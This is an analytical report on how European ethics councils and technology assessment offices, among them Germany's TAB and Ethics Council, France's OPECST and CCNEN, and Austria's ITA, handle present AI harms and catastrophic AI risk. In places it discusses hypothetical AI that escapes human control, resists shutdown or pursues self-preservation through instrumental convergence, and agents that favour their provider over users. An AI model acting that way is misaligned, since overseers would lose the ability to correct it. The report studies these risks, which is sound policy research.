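# Continental European ethics councils and technology assessment offices as common venues for AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

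## The bodies, the ethics–safety split and the claim to be tested

Ethics councils and technology assessment offices are public bodies that advise governments and parliaments on how science and technology may affect people. Many continental European countries have one or both. An ethics council is a standing group of appointed members, including scientists, lawyers, doctors, philosophers and theologians, who advise on moral questions. A technology assessment (TA) office studies the possible consequences of a technology, usually for a parliament, and describes what legislators could do about them. Several of these bodies had worked on genetics, energy and medicine for decades before they took up artificial intelligence.

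Many of these councils and offices have a general mandate, meaning a remit that covers all technologies or all ethical questions. In English-speaking countries, by contrast, worry about AI has often come from two groups that distrust each other. One is AI ethics, work and advocacy centred on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and concentrated power. The other is AI safety, which centres on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving advanced AI. Its worst cases are catastrophic risks, meaning death or damage on a very large scale, and existential risks, which would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Does a general mandate keep these concerns together?

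### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of damage the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects each side's complaints about the other.

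Critics from AI ethics say that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and never explain how AI would cause extinction. They describe the safety camp as a narrow group of mostly white, male and affluent people who have little to fear from a biased algorithm. They also think that talk of extinction draws money, students and regulators away from people who are suffering harm now. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss loss of control without sound arguments, and often with ridicule, while capabilities grow unpredictably and nobody has a method for making an advanced system's goals compatible with human ones. If they are right about that, work on algorithmic harms alone would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

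Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as stereotypes and list much common ground. People in both want strong regulation, doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, and ask for impact assessments before harm occurs. Two disagreements remain, one about facts and one about values. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that no one can control, while ethics researchers give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. Safety work also tends to aim at protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

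In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (March 2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure how far apart AI ethics and AI safety research are by comparing 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for the other 1,780 papers they combined an earlier review with publications from 35 laboratories and researchers. They used software to map which terms occurred together in the titles and abstracts, group the papers by topic, and score how close the two collections were in meaning each year. One of them then read every abstract in random order and sorted the papers into detailed categories of risk and of remedy, with at most three categories for each.

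As one would expect, terms such as injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition are typical of the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks are typical of the safety papers. Ethics researchers also often involve affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do, and only safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of models. Yet both fields work on faulty benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and how to explain a model's behaviour. The two collections have also become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the ethics average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for part of the recent change, because they make scientific prose more uniform.

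This is good evidence about research topics but weak evidence about institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers into ethics or safety by where they came from, so they assumed two fields from the start, as they acknowledge. Most of the organisations behind the safety papers are American or British, and none is an ethics council or TA office.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways people deal with the divide, which are more useful here than the word counts. In *radical confrontation*, people try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement*, they refuse to discuss the disagreement. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, both groups share a conference, committee or forum but talk past one another, each with its own agenda. In *critical bridging*, they map their disagreements and look for problems they can work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging but leave open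 which institutional designs would best produce people who understand both technical safety and society; Europe's advisory bodies are one candidate.

### Ethics councils

The German Ethics Council is the clearest example. Under the Ethics Council Act of 16 July 2007, in the translation published by the German Ethics Council (2007), it takes up questions of ethics, society, science, medicine and law that arise from research and development, "in particular in the field of the life sciences". This wording gives the life sciences priority without limiting the council to them, so it can write about AI without a change in the law. It may choose a subject itself or answer a request from the federal government or the Bundestag, the German parliament. It publishes opinions with recommendations for political and legislative action. The council first convened on 11 April 2008 and, as the University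 of Erfurt notes, succeeded a National Ethics Council that the government had set up in 2001.

France divides the work between two committees, and neither has a mandate as broad as the German one. The older is the national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, the CCNE. A presidential decree founded it in 1983 (CCNE, 2022), and it has had a place in statute since 1994. Its 46 members include lawyers, philosophers, economists, sociologists and people from religious traditions as well as doctors and biologists (CCNE, 2024). Article L1412-1 of the Public Health Code, as translated by French Business Law, gives it the ethical problems raised by advances in biology, medicine and health. The bioethics law of August 2021 added the health consequences of advances in any other field (CCNE, 2022). The remit therefore covers an algorithm that reads medical scans, but it covers one that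 ranks job applicants only if the algorithm damages somebody's health.

France has a separate committee, the CCNEN, for everything else digital. It began in December 2019 as a pilot under the CCNE and produced nine opinions, on subjects such as facial recognition, self-driving vehicles, chatbots and generative AI. A decree of 23 May 2024 made it permanent, according to the CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024). The prime minister appointed its members only in September 2025, according to the CCNEN's *Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination de ses membres* (2025). The CCNEN cannot compare AI with gene editing or nuclear power from its own experience. Within digital technology, though, its remit covers any kind of harm, from a stolen password to a catastrophe.

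The European Union's counterpart is the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Casiraghi (2023) traces it to a group of six advisers on biotechnology who began work for the European Commission in 1991. Members of the European Parliament complained that the advisers gave too much weight to the interests of research and too little to effects on society. The current group replaced them in 1997, with a remit covering all areas of science and technology.

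### Technology assessment offices

Technology assessment began in the United States Congress. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, gives two motives for the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Environmental damage had shaken the belief that technical progress was simply good, and Congress had far less expertise than the president's departments. OTA commissioned studies from outside experts, often at universities, and its own staff combined and evaluated the results for legislators. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats set the agenda, but OTA closed in 1995, after Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections. Congress's audit agency later took over some of its work.

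By then several European parliaments had adopted the idea, in quite different forms. In France the politicians do the assessing themselves. OPECST, the parliamentary office for scientific and technological choices, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, assisted by a scientific committee of 24 experts, according to *France*, a profile on the website of EPTA, the European network of such offices. The Assemblée nationale says the office's legal purpose is to inform parliament of the consequences of scientific and technological choices. The Dutch office, the Rathenau Instituut, keeps much more distance from politics. It belongs administratively to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and its own board decides the work programme, according to its page *Who we are*. The institute says it advises both chambers of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament, whether or not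 they have asked.

Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, TAB, falls between these two. Legislators choose the subjects, and scientists work on them without political instruction. Grunwald, who heads TAB, says the Bundestag puts the job out to tender every five years; the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has held the contract since 1990. TAB has delivered more than 200 reports, on subjects as varied as addictive use of electronic media, care robots, autonomous weapons, climate engineering and ChatGPT in schools. Its best-known study, from 2011, examined a long power cut across several regions and concluded that many people would die within days. Since 2023 TAB has also run a "Resilience Radar", which its *Assessing the impact of technology* (2025) describes as a search for trends that pose systemic risks to critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise from interactions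 across a whole society or infrastructure, as when a small fault spreads from one network to the next.

Austria and Switzerland have smaller offices. The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) in Vienna is a research institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences with about 18 researchers, according to EPTA's *Austria*. The Academy dates ITA's twice-yearly reports to parliament from 2017, and its *To be continued* records a further three-year contract from November 2022. TA-SWISS's *Foundation for Technology Assessment* explains that the federal act on research and innovation sets the mission of TA-SWISS in Bern. SCNAT's *Centre for Technology Assessment (TA-SWISS)* dates the office's founding to 1992. Rathenau Instituut's *Our partners abroad (4)* describes a director with eight staff, who write for citizens as well as parliament because the Swiss vote directly on so many questions.

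The European Parliament has its own panel for Scientific and Technological Options Assessment (STOA). The offices cooperate through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, which dates from 1990. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a full member must operate in Europe, serve a parliament, have its own budget and secretariat, and be competent in scientific and technical questions. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland take part. In November 2026, EPTA put its membership at 23.

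| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Size | Advises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Council | 2008 | Ethics Council Act, 2007 | 26 seats | Bundestag, federal government, public | German Ethics Council |
| CCNE (France) | 1983 | Presidential decree; statute since 1994 | 46 members | President, ministers, major institutions, public | CCNE |
| CCNEN (France) | 2024 | Prime minister's decree | 20 members and a president | Public authorities, public | CCNE du Numérique |
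| OPECST (France) | 1983 | Law 83-609 | 36 legislators | Both chambers of parliament | EPTA |
| Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) | 1986 | Government decree | About 60 staff | Dutch and European parliaments | Rathenau Instituut |
| TAB (Germany) | 1990 | Contract with the Bundestag | About 12 projects per 18-month round | Bundestag | Grunwald |
| TA-SWISS (Switzerland) | 1992 | Federal research and innovation act | Director and 8 staff | Parliament, administration, public | TA-SWISS |
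| ITA (Austria) | 1994 | Academy institute; contract with parliament | About 18 researchers | Parliament, ministries | EPTA |
| STOA (EU) | By 1990 | Body of the European Parliament | Panel of MEPs | European Parliament | Grunwald |

Ethics councils and TA offices give legislators different kinds of advice, and this affects everything they publish on AI. An ethics council tells legislators what it thinks they should do, while TAB sets out several courses of action with their costs, risks and likely conflicts. TAB leaves the choice to elected politicians because, in Grunwald's view, scientists cannot calculate which future a society should want.

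### The claim and three tests

The argument for expecting such bodies to hold the two concerns together is that a body answerable for all technology risks has no reason to take sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, above all funding and public attention. A researcher on algorithmic discrimination and a charity that funds work on loss of control both have something to gain from winning that struggle, but a permanent, publicly funded office does not. Parliament can criticise the office for missing a scandal over welfare software and equally for missing a disaster, and its staff may have worked on addictive media one year and a national blackout the next.

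That is plausible, but a body with no reason to choose a camp may still have no reason to join the two. An office with room for a dozen projects can leave out either concern, or both, without being hostile to anyone. A mandate also cannot settle the factual disagreement that Bristow and colleagues describe. Council members who think the prospect of uncontrollable AI is negligible will spend their time on present harms, as an AI ethics researcher would, even if they have no loyalty to a camp. And some mandates are narrower than they look, such as the CCNE's, which is tied to health.

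So the claim needs testing against what the bodies have published, and three questions separate the possible results.

- **Same body:** has one body taken up both present harms and catastrophic risks from AI? A passing mention is too little. A reasoned judgement that some danger is remote is enough, since the body has then examined it.
- **Same analysis:** has the body examined both in one piece of work, with the same concepts or methods, and considered how they bear on each other? Two chapters under one cover do not meet this test.
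- **Same remedies:** has the body proposed a measure, or set one out as an option, and justified it by both kinds of harm?

A body can pass the same-body test and fail the other two. EPTA's lists of recent German work include a brief titled "KIxBio" (KI is the German abbreviation for AI), on research risks, security and the spread of bioweapons, and a project on AI in the cultural and media industries. One office can produce both with different experts, for different committees, without anyone having to ask whether the dangers have a common cause. This is an example of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's compartmentalised coexistence. The parties share a venue but divide the labour cleanly, so neither may take up a problem that belongs to both fields.

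A common analysis also does not lead automatically to common remedies. Both research fields work on explaining how a model reaches its outputs, but the ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection treat explanation mainly as a way to hold someone accountable after a system has failed, while the safety papers treat it as a way to prevent the failure. A person refused a loan needs reasons she can understand and contest, while an engineer looking for hidden goals in a model needs access to its internal workings. Remedies can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets outsiders check it for bias but also lets attackers remove its safeguards. A council that analysed both effects together might reasonably recommend openness for some models and secrecy for others, so a failure to propose common remedies is not always a fault.

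Conversely, Bristow and colleagues found that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals while disagreeing about what the danger is. Two working groups that never met could both recommend independent audits, one because of discrimination and the other because of sabotage. The same-remedies test therefore depends on the reasons a body gives as well as the measure it names.

Even if a body passed all three tests, that would not show that its mandate was the cause. Its members might never have belonged to either camp, or the dispute might never have taken hold in their country. Comparing bodies with broad and narrow mandates would help identify the cause. France allows a partial comparison because it has one committee for health and another for digital technology.

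## How AI questions reach the agenda, and who sits on the bodies

An office with a general mandate may study any technology, but it cannot cover every subject. It covers catastrophic AI risk only if somebody proposes the subject, nobody with a veto objects, and the people who then write about it take it seriously. Germany, France and Austria organise these steps quite differently.

### How the Bundestag chooses TAB's subjects

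The Bundestag's rules of procedure make its research committee responsible for commissioning technology assessments. Any parliamentary group or other committee may propose a subject (Bundestag, 2025). A small panel of rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, prepares the research committee's decision. The committee agrees a budget and timetable with the head of TAB, whose scientists carry out the study. The rapporteurs then consider whether to accept the finished report. They decide by consensus, from choosing subjects to accepting reports (TAB, 2026), so a single group can hold up a subject that most of the Bundestag wants.

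The latest round began in spring 2026, when the committee's chair, Karl Lauterbach, asked for ideas. According to TAB, about 50 proposals came in. The rapporteurs made a preliminary selection, TAB drew up project plans, and the committee approved the 2026/27 programme on 24 June. It consists of three full projects and nine shorter studies, roughly one for every four proposals, and runs until the end of 2027. Six more proposals will become short briefs.

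AI topics did well in this competition. TAB will study AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as well as AI in healthcare, in culture and the media, and in the humanities and social sciences. Another project is on "Law as Code", drafting laws in a form that computers can process. TAB describes the agents project as covering "potential and risks", which could include agents that escape human control but doesn't require the project to study them.

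The previous programme suggests which topics are usually approved. In 2024 and 2025 TAB completed or began studies of deepfakes, AI in schools, AI in local power grids, and the analysis of staff data in public administration, where it warned of algorithmic discrimination. None of its studies was about general AI or loss of control. But the Bundestag commissioned one on AI and biological weapons, so the consensus rule does not entirely exclude catastrophic risks.

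The German Ethics Council can take up a subject without any party's consent, but it wrote its 2023 opinion on AI at the request of the president of the Bundestag. When the council acts on its own initiative, its agenda depends on what its members think is worth their time.

### A two-page Austrian note on existential risk

The Austrian Parliament has published a paper on existential risk from AI, *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (ITA-AIT, 2018). ITA and the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), a research organisation, wrote it in May 2018 for a series that monitors future topics for legislators. The text was last updated in November 2022 and is less than two pages long.

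ITA-AIT begin with AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the program Libratus's victory over four leading poker players in 2017. They then list three open questions: what AI systems could become within a few years, which goals these systems will pursue, and what this will do to people and society.

ITA-AIT write that deep learning systems form their own concepts and models of the world from enormous datasets, which makes their development hard to predict. With exponential growth in data and computing power, they write, these systems could within a few years learn so fast, and in such complex ways, that individual and political control of them "appears impossible". They add that the systems' models of the world might differ greatly from human ones and lead to different strategies of action.

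This is close to what AI safety researchers fear, but the argument is thin. ITA-AIT infer loss of control directly from unpredictability. A bank cannot predict every trade its dealers will make, yet it can limit what they may buy and how much they may lose. The note does not explain why such limits would fail against advanced AI. It also does not define existential risk, describe how a catastrophe would unfold or estimate its likelihood. Even after the 2022 update, it names no AI system more recent than 2017. It does not discuss discrimination or surveillance, so it does not analyze present and catastrophic harms together.

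It ends without a recommendation or a next step. That is odd, since the monitoring reports are meant to propose subjects for further study, as ITA's *Forever chemicals, financial influencers, glacier melt* (2025) explains. ITA's *KI-Agenten* (May 2025), a six-page note on AI agents, is much more useful to a legislator. It covers the technology, the relevant EU law and the gaps in that law, then proposes a short study and continued monitoring.

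The agents note also shows how the concern had changed. ITA observe that agents can pursue goals without close human supervision, and that unreliable agents controlling robots could damage property or injure people. But their worry about goals is whether an agent will really book the cheapest flight or favour a company that does business with its provider. Their other topics are private data and liability for unwanted payments. They mention neither existential risk nor the 2018 note.

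Later AI subjects in the series include sustainable data centres and AI tutors (November 2025) and the loss of skills and entry-level jobs (ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt*, 2026). Generative AI and democracy received a full study for parliament in 2025, but there is no sign that the 2018 questions ever received one.

### What French legislators made of existential risk

At OPECST the legislators write the reports themselves. For its fortieth anniversary in July 2023, the office chose four scientific controversies to discuss, including whether AI is a threat. The same month, the governing boards of both chambers jointly asked it for a report on new developments in AI, a procedure its president called rare.

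OPECST appointed two deputies and two senators to write the report, according to its minutes, *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). They were two women and two men from four political tendencies. One of them, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat in the 2024 election and could not sign the report because only sitting members may. The other three presented it in November 2024, sixteen months after the request.

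*ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) has about a dozen pages on general AI and existential risk, in the same chapter as disinformation, deepfakes, cyberattacks and France's dependence on American companies. Later chapters cover jobs, energy use, health and culture. So by the first of the three tests, one body has taken up both kinds of harm.

The rapporteurs define general AI as a system able to perform any human cognitive task, and the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses people in every ability. They judge general AI possible but not certain, the singularity less probable, and existential risk less probable still. This ordering is sound if each event requires the one before it, because an event cannot be more probable than something it requires. But a legislator cannot learn from it whether the danger is one in ten or one in a million. It also leaves out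 catastrophes that do not require AI to surpass people in everything, such as an AI helping someone release a pathogen.

Sabatou and colleagues are inconsistent about how near general AI is. They write that no rational analysis justifies predicting it in the short or medium term, but on the next page they write that scaling laws, the tendency of models to improve with more data and computing power, make its arrival fairly probable. They then call those laws a conjecture and cite investors and press reports suggesting that progress was slowing. About a year later, a speaker at an OPECST session acknowledged that some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined.

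The rapporteurs sort opinion into three camps:

- **Techno-pessimists**, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, see AI as an existential risk.
- **Moderate pessimists**, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, do not know whether general AI will arrive but want precautions in case it does.
- **Techno-optimists**, such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, think the real problems are the tangible ones in today's systems.

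Sabatou and colleagues prefer the optimists' approach because it suits pragmatic rules better. They treat the techno-pessimists largely as a front for transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia suggested to them that alarm about AI helps technology companies sell complementary products, such as the brain implants made by Musk's Neuralink. The rapporteurs conclude that techno-pessimism rests on transhumanist beliefs and has no scientific basis, and that AI needs "demystifying" to protect citizens from it.

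This may be a good reason to distrust Musk, but not to dismiss the risk, because whether developers can control a system more capable than themselves does not depend on the motives of the people who raise the alarm. The camps are also less distinct than they look. The rapporteurs associate the 2023 pause letter with the techno-pessimists, yet they name Bengio among its signatories and place him with the moderates, whose position they consider scientifically better founded.

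The term "techno-pessimist" and the call to demystify AI come from a 2017 OPECST report. A permanent office is expected to draw on its earlier work, but here OPECST carried a judgement made before ChatGPT into a report about what ChatGPT had changed. The published summary, OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), opens with the "irrational anxieties" and excessive expectations that AI provokes.

None of the rapporteurs' 18 recommendations is aimed at loss of control. For the February 2025 summit in Paris, they proposed ending what they saw as an exclusive focus on risk since the British summit of 2023. They also wanted the summit to discuss education, culture and digital sovereignty, and they wanted oversight by the United Nations. The recommendation closest to AI safety is to revive Confiance.ai, a French programme to make AI dependable in energy, defence, transport and industry. Dependable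 systems would help against both everyday failures and disasters, but according to the minutes, the rapporteurs supported the programme because it was cheap, effective and useful to industry.

### The European network's common subject

EPTA's members choose a subject each year for a joint report. The 2024 subject was "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy", and both TAB and OPECST contributed to the report. Every parliament has a stake in that subject, whatever its members think about general AI. OPECST's rapporteurs cite the joint report in their pages on disinformation.

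The new projects EPTA lists are mostly about particular uses and their effects. They include German projects on AI agents and Law as Code, Dutch projects on digital autonomy and on whether convenience serves people, and an Austrian project on public-sector data. Recent German briefs cover AI-assisted interpreting and data centres in space. Titles are limited evidence of what a project covers, since a study of agents could have a long chapter on control. A subject that members study jointly is also a poor guide to what STOA (the European Parliament's panel) or any other member has studied alone.

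### Who sits on the bodies

Legislators make up OPECST and supervise TAB, but the Ethics Council Act bars them from the German Ethics Council. The president of the Bundestag appoints the council's 26 members, half proposed by the Bundestag and half by the government, for four-year terms and may reappoint each member once. They are to represent scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, legal, ecological and economic concerns. The list does not include computer science or security, so the council has AI specialists only if the politicians who nominate members look for them, whereas TAB can commission outside experts for each study.

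One such specialist is Judith Simon, professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg. Her declaration of interests to the council, *Abfrage Interessenerklärung*, lists membership of the government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019. Since 2018 she has also belonged to a committee on security-relevant research, meaning research that others could misuse to cause serious harm. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, runs the committee with the DFG, the country's main research funder.

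Simon's posts make her well placed to link the council and the joint committee, since someone who has considered how to handle dangerous virus research could ask whether similar rules should apply to dangerous AI research. But her list of posts doesn't show what she argued in meetings. A council opinion on AI that used the joint committee's concepts or cases would be better evidence. Most of the other advisory posts she lists concern digital society, privacy, employee data and democracy. If members bring with them what they work on most, she would carry data ethics between bodies more readily than catastrophic risk.

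The institutions overlap too, since the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB also works with ITA on the Austrian monitoring series, according to the list of contributors in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026). AI agents have come up in both countries. In 2024–25 TAB published a brief on "large action models", which operate software for a user, and raised questions of privacy, trust and regulation. The Austrian note of May 2025 covers the same kind of model and many of the same problems, and in 2026 the Bundestag approved its own project on agents. The shared institute may have helped spread the subject, and a particular view of it, between the two countries. It may equally have made no difference, since agents were attracting attention everywhere by then. The partner on the 2018 note was AIT, so the Karlsruhe researchers had no experience of working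 on it to draw on.

### Subjects without a sponsor

A negotiated agenda favours subjects that already fall within a committee's remit. The Bundestag handbook lists which committees have considered TAB's reports. Between 2010 and 2016 the economics committee dealt with 22, as lead or in an advisory role, while the defence and interior committees dealt with four each. Neither of those two appears in the list for 2017 to March 2022. These figures show where reports went, not necessarily where the ideas came from, but they suggest that the committees that regularly use TAB's work are those for food, health, energy and the environment. A health committee has an obvious reason to ask about AI in hospitals, but no committee is clearly responsible for AI that escapes human control.

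The Austrian note avoided this problem because a two-page text in a monitoring series costs little and commits nobody. A full study needs money and a customer, and the subject may have been dropped for lack of these, although one case cannot prove this. TAB has a similar early-warning instrument, the Resilience Radar, but the rapporteurs have set its work plan until 2028, and it is organised by infrastructure. The Radar could cover loss of control as an infrastructure risk, since TAB's work on energy already warns that cyber threats and growing complexity make technical systems harder to control.

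Parliamentary timetables also cause delay. After Germany's early election in 2025, the rapporteurs resumed their monthly meetings only in September. The project on AI agents, approved in June 2026, belongs to a programme that runs to the end of 2027. The Bundestag may therefore wait eighteen months for findings on a technology already widely used.

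## How technology assessment offices judge uncertain AI futures

The Bundestag's eighteen-month wait for a study of AI agents illustrates a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions have adjusted to the technology by then, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct attempts to control it. For example, a welfare office that has replaced its caseworkers with software can't easily switch the software off.

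Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma, recommended making choices that people could still correct once they found a mistake. Genus and Stirling list ways to do this, such as keeping different technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and running many small units instead of a few large ones. They complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument.

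Relying on later correction suits everyday AI harms. A city, for example, can try out a system in one district and keep the old procedure running beside it. This remedy suits catastrophe less well, because an AI system that resisted shutdown would take away people's ability to correct it. That is a reason to examine loss of control early, while the evidence is thin. The strength of that reason depends on how an office judges claims about events that have never happened.

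### Vision assessment

Technology assessment offices rarely make a single forecast. According to Grunwald, they need to know which developments are possible, plausible or probable, and should disclose their assumptions and value judgements. They can judge how likely a blackout is because engineers know how a power grid fails, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about superintelligent AI.

For such cases, researchers at ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, have been developing a method called vision assessment since 2012. Frey, Dobroc and colleagues, in *Vision Assessment*, set out the theory. A vision here is any picture of the future that a technology might bring. Researchers study what it assumes and also what it does to people now, because a vision can attract money, coordinate laboratories and prompt new laws long before anyone knows whether it will come true. The method has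 no fixed procedure, but a study of uncontrollable AI would go roughly as follows:

1. **Collect the claims.** Researchers gather statements of the vision from papers, open letters and company announcements, and note the metaphors and tone as well as the content.
2. **Expose the assumptions.** The claim that AI will escape human control presupposes, among other things, that capabilities keep growing, that chips and electricity suffice, that somebody gives the system access to important machinery, and that nobody can cut it off in time.
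3. **Ask who gains.** A frightening forecast can raise a company's value, win a laboratory its next grant or make a bill look urgent.
4. **Judge plausibility.** Researchers compare the assumptions with what is known and ask whether the path from the present to the imagined future holds together. They do not put a percentage on it.

Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that this is impossible for existential risk from AI, because nobody can prove or disprove such futures and there are too many possible paths to reduce to a few scenarios. They add that numbers make a guess look precise and give its author the standing of an expert.

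The estimates they collected differ too much for an average to mean much, which supports their suspicion. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that systems built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned general AI to about 0.05%.

But an adviser who leaves out the probability is still making a judgement about likelihood. A legislator who can fund one more study has to decide whether loss of control deserves it, and an adviser who calls the danger implausible is in effect advising her not to fund it. She cannot tell how small the chance is from that word, or from OPECST's ranking of AI risks, and the size of the chance matters even under a precautionary rule that does not wait for certainty. A rough range with its assumptions stated would be easier to criticise than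 a word like "implausible".

### Nordmann's argument against speculative ethics

This reluctance rests on an older argument about nanotechnology. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who debated immortality, mind-reading machines and other radical alterations of human beings. They start with a possible development and move to a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if science can extend life indefinitely, then we must settle who has a right to it. By the second half, the "if" has dropped out and a remote possibility looks inevitable. Nordmann also gives an AI example: if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, then we need to change the criminal law to hold machines responsible.

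Nordmann objects that foresight deserves no trust if it depends on credulity, and that ethicists who devote scarce ethical concern to incredible futures neglect technologies that are already changing lives. Nordmann also holds that some questions about radically altered humans are unintelligible. This is less of a problem for AI safety, where it is clear enough what it means to ask whether operators can still switch a system off. The distinction between machines that the laws of nature allow and machines that humans can build is more relevant.

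None of this rules out concern about the future. Nordmann contrasts the "if and then" with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if present warming continues. That statement leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and what could stop it. They can investigate both questions by studying the present and the past. Claims about AI could meet the same standard. A warning about loss of control is useful if it leads someone to check what current systems do when their developers try to restrict them.

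The best reply to Nordmann is that, because attention is scarce, people should direct it where it does the most good. That depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and whether early thought could change the outcome, so a remote disaster may deserve more attention than a certain nuisance. Nobody can tell which remote possibilities matter without first thinking about them, and a rule against speculation would mean dismissing them unexamined. Collingridge's dilemma strengthens this reply, because an ethicist who waits until a problem has arrived will often find it hard to fix. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which is mainly about computing, adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

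This reply rebuts the scarcity argument, but it does not defend writers who introduce a possibility with an "if" and then treat it as fact. Nordmann is right to criticize them.

Reinhard Heil is a direct link between this argument and German work on AI. Nordmann thanked him, among others, for comments on the 2007 article. Heil later worked with Nordmann and Grunwald on *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* (Loesch, Boehle and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper about how to assess imagined futures. In 2024 he began leading a project on whether AI could escape human control.

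### One project in two halves

That project was one of two subprojects of "Systemic and Existential Risks of AI", which ITAS carried out in 2024 and 2025 with money from the federal research ministry. Heil's subproject dealt with uncontrollable AI as an existential risk, and the other dealt with systemic risks. The Bundestag did not commission the research, so the result is not a TAB report, but ITAS does both kinds of work.

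ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* explains that ITAS grouped systemic and existential risks because researchers have no consistent approach to assessing either. They do have ways to assess AI's direct consequences for an affected person or company. ITAS did not intend the project to unite AI ethics with AI safety, although its work on systemic risk includes much that AI ethics researchers care about.

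Heil's team planned a literature review, then a Delphi survey, and then interviews to relate the results to Germany. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The review appeared in January 2026. ITAS's list of publications from the subproject also includes conference talks and a 2024 interview in the journal TATuP, but no Delphi results. The survey could have tested whether a wider group of experts shared the reviewers' opinion of the subject.

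A Delphi survey can cover both present AI harms and catastrophic risks. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports one in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks in late 2025, ranging from familiar harms to unprecedented catastrophes. The experts also said which groups were most vulnerable and most responsible. They expected dangerous capabilities to be among the sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. Expert opinion is not proof, but a common scale makes people compare risks that might go uncompared in separate subprojects.

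In 2025 ITAS also offered up to €70,000 for an outside technical study, described in its *Existential risk of AI*. Bidders were to examine which conditions doomsday scenarios require and how many of those conditions already hold, rather than the scenarios themselves. They had to separate verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture. ITAS wanted to know how to test for dangerous capabilities and dangerous combinations of capabilities, and which outside conditions, such as access to resources and connections between systems, could allow a capability to lead to a loss of control.

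ITAS also asked about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will adopt similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. This is one of the main arguments for expecting loss of control. In *Open call*, miller-max (2025) advertised the tender on an online forum as a way to reach a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. But ITAS wanted the conditions checked one at a time, as Nordmann recommends in the Netherlands example, and had not asked for a probability.

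The tenders for the systemic half covered AI's environmental effects and the behaviour of interacting agents. ITAS observed that companies could switch off several malfunctioning chatbots without much harm, but that comparable interactions among autonomous agents in critical infrastructure "might spell disaster", such as a blackout.

### The review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024. They looked for papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI". The search returned 233 records, of which 45 were duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI and risk, how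 it treated time and probability, and which material and social conditions it considered.

Many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, using games, benchmarks or lists of abilities in which a machine might surpass them. A considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire these. The papers often discuss general AI without clearly defining it. The reviewers found many thresholds and calculated probabilities for timing, as well as accounts of a sudden leap that would leave people almost no time to respond.

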